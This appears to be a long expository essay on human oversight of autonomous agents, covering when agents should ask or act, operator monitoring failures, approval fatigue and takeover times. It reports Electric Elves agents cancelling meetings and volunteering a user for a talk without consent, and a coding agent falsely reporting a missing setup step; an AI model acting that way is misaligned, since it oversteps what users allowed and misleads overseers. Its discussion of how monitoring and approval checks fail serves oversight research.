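The rule compares four outcomes, since the agent may act or not, and the user may or may not want the action. Let *p* be the probability that she wants it. Let *B* be how much better off she is if the agent acts when she wants it to, which is also what wrong inaction costs her. Let *C* be how much worse off she is if the agent acts when she doesn't want it to. Acting then has the higher expected value when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

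*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose the drone is circling the second tower when the operator types "that's enough". She may want it to move on to the next tower, or she may only mean that it has enough pictures of a dark streak. If she wants it to move on, leaving at once saves ten minutes. If she doesn't, half the tower goes unphotographed and the repeat visit takes her 90 minutes. Leaving therefore saves time on average only if the probability that she wants it to move on is above 90 / (10 + 90), or 0.9. At a probability of 0.8, leaving would lose her ten minutes on average, while at 0.95 it would save her five.

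The threshold depends on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that inaction is worse for a user in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. If leaving at once would save the operator 30 minutes, the drone should leave at a threshold of 0.75.

The drone can also ask what she meant, which costs her an interruption whatever the answer is. If the interruption costs *k* minutes and she always answers correctly, asking is worth 10*p* − *k* on average. It beats carrying on when *p* is above *k*/10, and it beats leaving when *p* is below 1 − *k*/90. This gives two thresholds instead of one:

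| Cost of interrupting her | Carry on circling | Ask | Leave without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| 2 minutes | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| 5 minutes | Below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.94 | Above 0.94 |
| 9 minutes | Below 0.90 | Never better | Above 0.90 |

So if a question takes two minutes of her time, the drone should ask even when it is 95% sure.

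The calculation is reliable only if the probability is accurate. If the drone calculates a probability of 0.95 in cases where it is right 85% of the time, it will leave without asking and lose her five minutes on average. The losses used in the calculation are also guesses, though LookOut let users set them or set the thresholds directly.

The rule also doesn't cover permission. An agent can be almost certain what its operator wants and still have no right to do it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore rules out any outside action, however favourable its expected value, when the agent doesn't know whether it is authorized, but still allows the agent to ask.

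### When nobody answers

The calculation for asking assumed that the operator would reply. If the user ignored LookOut's question, LookOut waited and then withdrew the offer. The wait was longer when LookOut estimated that the user was more likely to want help. Withdrawing the offer does little harm when the question concerns one person's calendar. But an agent that works with other people often can't drop the question, because they are waiting for the answer too.

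Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, ran into this with Electric Elves, a system of office assistants for their research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent, called Friday, that could move meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. In an early version Friday learned from examples when to ask. It then waited indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. Some dramatic failures followed:

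- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The time limit ended the wait, but it gave the decision back to an agent that had asked for help because it wasn't good at such decisions.

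Scerri and colleagues proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. In the strategy H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides alone. A D step gains time but does some harm, for instance by postponing a meeting, so in HDA the agent asks, postpones and then decides alone. To value a strategy, the agent takes the expected quality of a decision at each possible moment, subtracts the harm from waiting and from any postponement, and multiplies the result by the probability that the decision is made at that moment. It then adds up the results for all the moments.

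The agent should therefore take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting any longer exceeds the benefit of having the user decide. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked and eventually took the decision back. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was no better than deciding alone, because users took about an hour on average to answer on a handheld device, which is too long to keep a large group waiting.

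The new version ran around the clock from June to December 2000 for about ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without asking. None of the earlier failures recurred. This evidence is encouraging but slightly circular, because the developers had set the costs with those failures in mind and had ruled out a fourth postponement of any meeting. The developers were also among the users. Users could add their own prohibitions, and some forbade moving meetings to lunchtime. Some also started arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

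The drone can wait more easily. It can ask the operator about the car park, photograph the far side of the second tower while it waits, ask again, and fly home if it still has no answer. Deciding alone would be a bad last step here because the agent's fallback should be safe.

Software agents can also look for the answer themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information. The agent can search its records, ask, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can withdraw the question if a later search succeeds. The higher the penalty for interrupting, the longer the agent should search before asking. In one example, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1. An agent with no other work should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is at most 1.5, but only after three failed searches if it is 8.

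Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the answer can arrive while it is busy, so an agent that asks a lot isn't necessarily a bad one. When several agents share one person, which question the person should answer first depends on all the others. An urgent question may have to wait if its agent is likely to find the answer alone and another agent is not. In simulations, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, which makes asking look better than it is.

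### Learning where to act alone

All these calculations depend on how good the agent's own decisions are, which its designers often don't know before they put it to work. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, have the agent learn this from the operator's reactions. In the version they test, a person may carry out the action, approve it beforehand, watch and override it if necessary, or leave the agent unsupervised.

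Each approval, refusal or override updates the agent's estimate of how the person will respond to that action in that situation. The agent then picks the permitted autonomy level with the lowest expected cost, including the person's effort. It must get a person's agreement before trying a level outside its current permissions, a rule Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

They tested this on a simulated robot that delivered packages around a campus. The robot could see each door's colour, but the colours meant different things in different buildings, so it had to learn from feedback which doors it could open. On its first delivery, it asked a person to approve 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th, it asked for no approvals, carried out 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to learn a single repeated delivery and about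 375 when the deliveries varied.

No real people took part, and the simulated person responded consistently. This matters because the system learns what its operator will accept, which may not be what is safe. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system can only be as competent as the operator believes it to be. An operator could also easily overestimate its competence, which worries me less in a delivery robot than in a power station.

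*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. The results of past actions are better evidence of reliability than operator approvals, because a tired operator who approves everything teaches the system that approval is no longer needed.

Learning to defer applies a similar idea to single decisions. A program trains on cases that both it and a person have answered, and learns to hand over those where the person is likely to do better. Software that looks for cracks in the drone's photographs might learn to send pictures of wet concrete to an engineer. If the engineer is just as bad at judging wet concrete, deferring doesn't improve the result, so the software's uncertainty alone is not enough reason to defer.

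*Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) extends this to tasks with many steps, such as driving. A manager program chooses at each step whether the person or the agent acts, and learns only from the team's performance. It clearly outperformed other ways of managing the team, but the test was a simulated grid in which team members moved different numbers of squares at a time. A real driver needs time to resume control, so a manager could not switch back and forth at every step.

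### When errors come in clusters

A mistake can also make the next one more likely. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result then misleads it again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses invented numbers to show how this strengthens the case for review. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, and errors don't spread, the total cost is lowest with no reviews. If unreviewed errors add to each other, the total cost is lowest when about a fifth of the actions are reviewed. That share rises to almost all of them if errors still add to each other and the harm is 0.8 of the cost of a review.

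Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, build a model in which the risk changes over time. They distinguish state incidents, in which the agent gets a fact about its project or surroundings wrong, from action incidents, in which it attempts or reports something it can't or mustn't do. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing when it had already seen the step in the code. The expected rate of incidents of type *i* at time *t* is

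λᵢ(*t*) = μᵢ(*e*) + Σⱼ Σₛ φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*, *e*).

The term μᵢ is a baseline rate, which applies even if nothing has gone wrong. The sums run over both types of incident *j* and the times *s* of all past incidents of each type. Each past incident adds an amount φᵢⱼ, which shrinks as the incident gets older. The letter *e* stands for the effort someone puts into checking, which by assumption can only lower the rates. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks.

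Suppose an agent has a baseline rate of one error every ten hours, and each error temporarily adds 0.4 errors per hour. Just after an error, the expected rate is 0.5 per hour, five times the baseline. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, checking reduces only the added part, so checking at half the maximum effort would lower the rate to 0.3 per hour.

To test whether real agents behave like this, they fitted models with and without the incident history and compared the models' predictions on held-out data. The first data set, AgentLogs, consists of coding sessions on GitHub, and its held-out part had 78 sessions with 52 incidents. Including the history improved predictions of when incidents occurred by 10.0 nats (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), a logarithmic measure of the probability a model assigned to the actual events. For timing and type together, the gain was 15.3 nats. On ODCV-Bench, in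 which agents work on tasks with conflicting objectives, the gain was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0).

These gains are modest, since 10 nats over the 52 incidents means that the model with the history made each one about 20% more probable on average. Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory and the error labels provisional. Errors may also cluster because a hard task produces several, so clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Recent errors are a warning either way, so the cause hardly matters to an operator deciding whether to take over. It matters more to one deciding how much to check, because catching an error prevents others only if it would have caused them.

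The rest of the evidence comes from a simulation in which a learning program chose when to switch between human and AI control and how much to check, using counters that rose with each incident and then faded. Its score combined project quality with penalties for operation, risk and switching, and higher was better. The program scored better than never switching, whether it started under AI control (−93.6 against −98.1) or human control (−94.7 against −96.0). Without the counters, it scored −97.2 when it started under human control, which was worse than never switching. But the counters did not help two other learning algorithms.

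In the model, the best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors. When the AI started in control, the best schedule put the human in charge 0.9% of the time if this effect was half its standard strength, 46.4% at standard strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times. Nobody has measured the effect's strength for most agents, so an operator could not yet use the model to set a schedule.

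The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each incident promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let incidents pile up before anyone takes over, which may make steady supervision more valuable. In practice, people often find errors late, and a takeover rule based on recent errors cannot respond to errors nobody has found. An operator who learns of mistakes days later therefore has reason to keep checking even when the record shows no recent errors.

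## How the operator monitors the agent, and why monitoring fails

To catch a mistake, the operator needs an idea of what the agent should be doing and a signal that shows when it is doing something else, and she has to look at that signal while she still has time to act. If the drone is circling the second tower, for example, she has to know that it should have reached the north side by now with about 60% of its battery left. The tablet has to show the drone's position and battery level, and she has to look at it before the battery is too low for the drone to get home.

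Because the operator didn't choose the route, she can only compare the drone's flight with loose expectations, such as steady progress around the tower.

The signal can also be missing when every sensor works. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it. If one of the drone's motors is wearing out, the flight computer runs it harder, and the picture stays steady until the motor reaches its limit. An operator flying by hand might notice that she keeps having to correct to the same side.

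The operator's grasp of what is happening is called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automation, divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For example, the drone operator perceives that the battery is at 40%, understands that a headwind is draining it faster than planned, and anticipates that the drone won't finish its work on the tower. If she only reads the battery level, she may not notice the problem.

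### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants in which automatic controls ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. She argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which often means handling rare and difficult situations. Designers also make mistakes, and these can cause serious problems in operation. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018) repeated the point 35 years later that taking people out of the operation of a system does not take human error out of it.

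Bainbridge's next premise is that operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. Fine timing fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when she takes over. Her knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted that the supervisors of her day had once run their plants by hand and still relied on that experience, which later generations would not have.

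The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring has much less information to work with if she must act quickly.

Bainbridge cites experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals. From these and similar studies she concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Some plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

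Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer "an impossible task", and her last premise would hold even for an operator who never got tired. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, then asked a person to check them. The operator can't check them all in real time, because the computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should now be the standard.

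In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. Better automation makes the problem worse, because an operator who rarely has to intervene gets less practice. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

Much of this argument still holds, but the last premise is too strong as a general claim, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. The drone operator can easily see whether the photographs are sharp, even though she could not plan a better route through shifting gusts. The premises about skill and current knowledge matter most when a person must take over quickly, and less for a coding agent, which can usually pause while the programmer reads.

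### Experiments on operators out of the loop

Bainbridge relied on reasoning and examples from industry, but other researchers later tested parts of her argument. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people carry out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. People with less situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If so, an operator can lose track of the situation even while looking at the screen.

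The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised pooled this experiment with 17 others. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated and the results from lowest to highest, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
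|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

One of the 18 studies, by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), shows the pattern clearly. It used a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person supervises from a distance. More automation went with better routine performance (0.32) and much lower workload (−0.78), but also with less awareness (−0.63) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.41).

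Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020). In the meta-analysis, the effect was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects actions. In those six, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure rests on very little data, since only nine of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested a breakdown. It is still worrying for anyone supervising an agent, because an agent by definition chooses its own actions.

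Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) matters here because few participants in other studies were professionals. It tested nuclear plant operators in a simulator, comparing manual test procedures with three degrees of software automation. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling faults, and it improved their awareness on the measure used.

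Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the software helping the operators kept working, so it is unsurprising that more help did no harm. They also object that the awareness measure covered which readings were important but not their values, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

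The first objection is convincing, but it limits the scope of the lumberjack effect as well as that of the study. Power station operators have to deal with stuck valves as well as faulty software, and the study gives some reason to think that automation does not harm their response to a stuck valve. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether professionals respond worse when the automation itself fails.

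Research on driving is mixed too. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness with either kind of automation than when driving manually. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), Vasta and Biondi described conflicting findings on whether partial automation affects drivers' workload or how often they look away from the road.

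*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared how people monitor ground and aerial vehicles. Eighteen participants supervised a simulated car or drone that moved by itself for about ten seconds before a sound warned of danger and up to three other vehicles approached at 15 metres per second. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction, or both. The screens were off when they had only the vest. After each trial, they described the hazards and rated their awareness and workload.

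| Interface | Awareness, ground | Awareness, air | Workload, ground | Workload, air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

People reported lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car, probably in part because hazards could come from 14 positions across three heights for the drone, compared with eight positions at one height for the car. The vest raised awareness and did not significantly change workload. People with no picture rated their awareness higher than people with screens alone.

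That result needs some caution. The analysis uses only participants' ratings, although they also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards. Wang, Xing and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which such ratings followed people's confidence more closely than what they actually knew. The sound also alerted everyone after ten seconds of waiting. The vest may therefore work well for showing an alerted operator where to look, but the experiment doesn't test whether she would still be alert after an uneventful hour.

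### Complacency and trust

An operator becomes complacent when she relies too heavily on a machine because it has worked well so far. Suppose her drone comes dangerously close to a tower on one flight in 500. If it flies twice every working day, such flights will be about a year apart on average. On all the other days, she loses nothing by looking away and can get other work done.

Her belief that today's flight will go well is right 99.8% of the time, so it would be unfair to call her simply careless. But whether she should keep watching also depends on how much damage a collision would do, and she can't learn that from a year of good flights.

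An operator's trust in a drone is well calibrated if it matches how reliable the drone is in each condition. The drone may hold its position well in a steady wind but badly in gusts, so she needs a different level of trust for each. To learn the difference, she has to see the drone work in both and find out afterwards when it went wrong. If she never looks at the results, she can't correct trust that is too high or too low.

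Too little trust also causes problems. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

The machine's own statements can also mislead the operator. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to accept a wrong decision from an automated decision maker when it expressed high confidence. They also examined less information, so they were less likely to find the evidence that would have corrected them. Displaying confidence therefore helps only if the machine is right more often when it expresses more confidence.

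### What transparent displays improve and cost

A transparent display shows what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. For the drone, the tablet could show the planned route, the crane that caused the detour and the battery level expected at landing. NASA training material recommends transparency to reduce the larger losses that occur when highly automated systems fail. Wang, Xing and colleagues cite a 2024 review of transparency research as evidence that a well-designed interface can improve awareness without adding workload.

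Monitoring has drawbacks that a workload score may not capture. Bainbridge argues that if the operator has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that she can follow, even when another method would work better. A drone that explained each correction for wind before making it would hit the concrete before she finished reading. Designers can avoid this by showing only the slower decisions, such as the choice of route, but then she has to trust the fast ones.

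If the flight computer has the wrong position, the tablet will still show a clear, well-explained route, but in the wrong place. Bainbridge favoured a suggestion to wire the main readings straight to the panel and use software only for the detail. A second position sensor or a look out of the window could give the drone operator a similar safeguard.

Even a perfect display is useful only if the operator looks at it. Bainbridge argued that if the controls hardly ever fail, operators will not watch screens that show the correct range for each reading. If the computer can work out the correct range, it can also compare the reading with that range and sound an alarm.

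### Watching and reviewing software agents

Developers often don't watch their coding agents continuously. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers, who each spent about 40 minutes working with their usual agent on a task from a real project. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise, and Park and colleagues used these to rework Sheridan's five functions into seven stages. They also looked for the stages in Reddit discussions, and the last column gives the number of passages they found for each stage in an initial sample of 30 threads.

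| Stage | What the developer does | Relation to Sheridan's functions | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes the goal, limits and tests of success, often with the agent's help | Planning, plus the first round of teaching | 204 |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's output while it works | Monitoring | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | New | 74 |
| Review | Inspects and tests the finished work | Formerly part of monitoring | 366 |
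| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teaching after an intervention | 127 |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction personally | Intervening | 40 |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that guide later work | Learning | 230 |

Planning and teaching merge into one stage because the plan, written in ordinary language, is also the agent's first instruction. Waiting is a separate stage because developers clearly distinguished it from monitoring. While their agents worked, one participant planned the next job and another sometimes watched YouTube. Some alternated between monitoring and waiting. They read for a while, left, and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong when they came back.

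Developers wrote five times as many passages about review as about monitoring. This count doesn't measure how they spend their time, and Park and colleagues had chosen the threads with the most material on supervision. Still, the developers gave a good reason to put effort into review. One said that a plan can't capture their full intent, and that the agent's guesses become visible only in the result.

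The study describes what developers do but doesn't measure whether it works. Its participants had seen Sheridan's five functions before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided up their work. The tasks lasted 40 minutes, so they reveal little about jobs that run for days. On Reddit, some developers described agents running for days without interruption, and others had agents check one another's work.

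When developers do monitor a model, some read the reasoning it writes as it works, but this reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

### Approval fatigue

A developer can also monitor an agent by approving each action before it happens. The agent stops until she responds, but this doesn't guarantee her attention, because a long run of harmless requests can lead her to approve by reflex. This is called approval fatigue, and it resembles how operators filled in the log without noticing the numbers.

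Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show that people rely less on individual approvals as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share was above 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

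These two changes fit together because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt the agent. Anthropic interprets the trend as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that manual approval was the default, so some users may have just changed the settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product.

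Fatigue could produce the same figures as justified trust. To tell them apart, researchers would have to count how many harmful requests people approve early and late in a long session, or compare interruptions with the mistakes that users missed. An interruption rate of 9% alone doesn't show whether experienced users catch nearly all mistakes or very few.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier, a program that checks each action in place of the user and either allows or blocks it. The classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Manual approval returns after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

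This should reduce fatigue considerably, since people no longer have to approve thousands of harmless commands. But it also recreates the problem in the first part of Bainbridge's argument, because the developer has to approve commands again in the sessions where the agent keeps running into trouble, possibly after weeks in which she approved nothing and followed little of the work. She will at least have time to read, which a plant operator might not.

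### Which remedies help

The most direct way to counter the loss of awareness is to keep the operator involved through intermediate automation. Endsley and Kiris's results support this, and the meta-analysis suggests that she should still choose at least some of the actions. For example, the drone could mark possible cracks while she decides where it flies next. But the meta-analysis found no intermediate level that gave the benefits of automation without the drawbacks.

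Individual experiments also disagree. In the one that Endsley and Kaber (1999) describe in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, more automation went with better awareness and higher workload, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) also warns that automation can harm performance if it only replaces the operator's load with a more diffuse one. A more basic difficulty with agents is that someone who delegates a job gains little if she has to keep choosing the actions, so this remedy makes most sense for the few choices that matter most.

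Practicing manual control does more to preserve operators' skill than to keep them alert. Bainbridge suggests having operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. The drone operator could easily fly the drone around one tower a week herself. Park and colleagues quote a developer who periodically rewrites a risky piece of code without the agent "to keep the map in my head".

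Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wants training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

Alerts handle the problem of attention better, because a machine can watch for a low battery all day. But they work only for conditions that somebody has specified, and when a danger is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose an alarm catches nearly every dangerous approach by the drone and sounds by mistake on only 2% of safe flights. If one flight in 500 is dangerous, the operator will hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and she may well silence the real one without looking. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the alarm more selective, at the risk of missing some dangerous approaches.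 Bainbridge also asks who will notice when the alarm itself stops working, and suggests "alarms on alarms" where necessary. But too many flashing lights will confuse the operator when she most needs to find the fault.

Reviewing results avoids the vigilance problem better than any of these. A reviewer chooses when to look, always has something to examine, and can stop when she is tired. She still needs enough skill and knowledge to recognise bad work, so review doesn't replace practice, and reviewing can become automatic, just as approving can. The drone operator can inspect the photographs later, but to keep the drone from hitting the concrete she needs a warning during the flight, early enough to act.

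## How the operator takes control back

The longer the operator needs to resume control, the earlier the warning has to come. Suppose an alarm sounds because the drone is drifting toward the second tower. The operator looks up from her email and finds the drone on the tablet. She works out how far it is from the concrete and which way the wind is pushing it, then decides whether to stop it, send it home or fly it herself. If she flies it, she switches to manual control and moves the stick, overshoots a little, and corrects until the drone holds still.

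When the gust has passed, the operator can hand control back to the drone, but its records may now be wrong. They may list concrete as photographed when she flew past it without taking a picture. The drone may also encounter the crane she has just avoided if it heads straight for the next point on its old route. She therefore needs to check its position, remaining plan and battery before handing control back.

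People don't always take these steps in order. A driver can brake before she knows why the alarm sounded, and that is often the right thing to do. But it means that an operator's use of the controls is poor evidence that she understands the situation.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements come from simulators in which the automated car lets the driver do something else until it requests a takeover. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* (Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, 2017) reports an experiment with 60 people. Some drove by hand, some watched the automated car drive, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet until the request came. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested more directly how well people understood the traffic. Its 34 participants watched animated traffic for 1 to 20 seconds,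 then placed the cars they remembered on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own car.

Other studies examined how long drivers take to settle down after taking back control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined two simulator studies of driving on city roads. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014) also used a simulator to study drivers resuming control, and Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* reports its result for 70 mph.

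| What the driver achieves | Time | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the road | 3–4 s after the request | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Has hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s after the request | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Switches off the automation | 7–8 s after the request | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Looks at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s after the request | Kuehn and colleagues |
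| Knows where the other cars are | 7–12 s of watching | Lu and colleagues |
| Judges their relative speeds | 20 s of watching or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Steadies speed and steering in a city | 8–10 s after taking over | Gruden and colleagues |
| Steadies the steering at 70 mph | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues |

Each of the first four times is how long it took for 90% of the highly distracted drivers to react. At least some of them were therefore driving before they had checked what was behind them. Even the drivers who had been watching the road reacted later than those driving by hand.

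Adding the rows together would not give a valid total, because they come from different experiments and the steps overlap. Settling times also depend heavily on what is measured. Gruden and colleagues found that drivers' heart rates took longer to settle than their driving did. They also cite a study in which about a quarter of drivers kept to their lane poorly for more than five minutes.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, from an earlier analysis of 520 cases. But the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a minority of drivers usually take far longer than the rest. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. According to EE World, they advised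 designers to allow for this whole range. A car designed only for the average would not give its slowest drivers enough time.

How much time the car can give depends on its distance from the hazard and its speed. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) treats a takeover as feasible if

(*d* − *s*) / *v* ≥ *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃.

Here *d* is the distance to the hazard, *s* is the distance the car must keep from it, and *v* is the car's speed. The driver needs *T*₁ to react, *T*₂ to take hold of the controls and *T*₃ to steady the car. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, detects a blocked lane 300 metres ahead and must stay 60 metres from it. The driver then has eight seconds, about enough for a distracted driver to switch off the automation but not to check the mirror. To give her 15 seconds, the car would have to detect the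 blockage from 510 metres away.

A takeover request can come too early, because a driver who sees no problem may take it for a false alarm. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed suggest allowing 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies, the suggested time was about six seconds longer than the average takeover time. Tailoring the warning to the driver seems sensible, but the car has to make its prediction before it knows how the driver will respond.

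Some cars on the road give much less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests in which two vehicles requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who waited for that request would almost certainly respond too late to keep the car in its lane.

Drivers who have to supervise the car all the time often take control back without a request from the system. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For these cases, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, the lowest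 time to collision in the five seconds after the assistance switched off was shorter than the lowest in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the lowest value came on average about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

This means that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken control, so a car that withdraws all its help at that moment does so too early. It doesn't show that taking over made things worse, because the gap was already closing and brakes take time to work.

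### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before responding, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator, who had been looking down toward her phone, looked up about a second before the impact, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before it. She turned the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg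 at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the actual operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking when it was driving the car.

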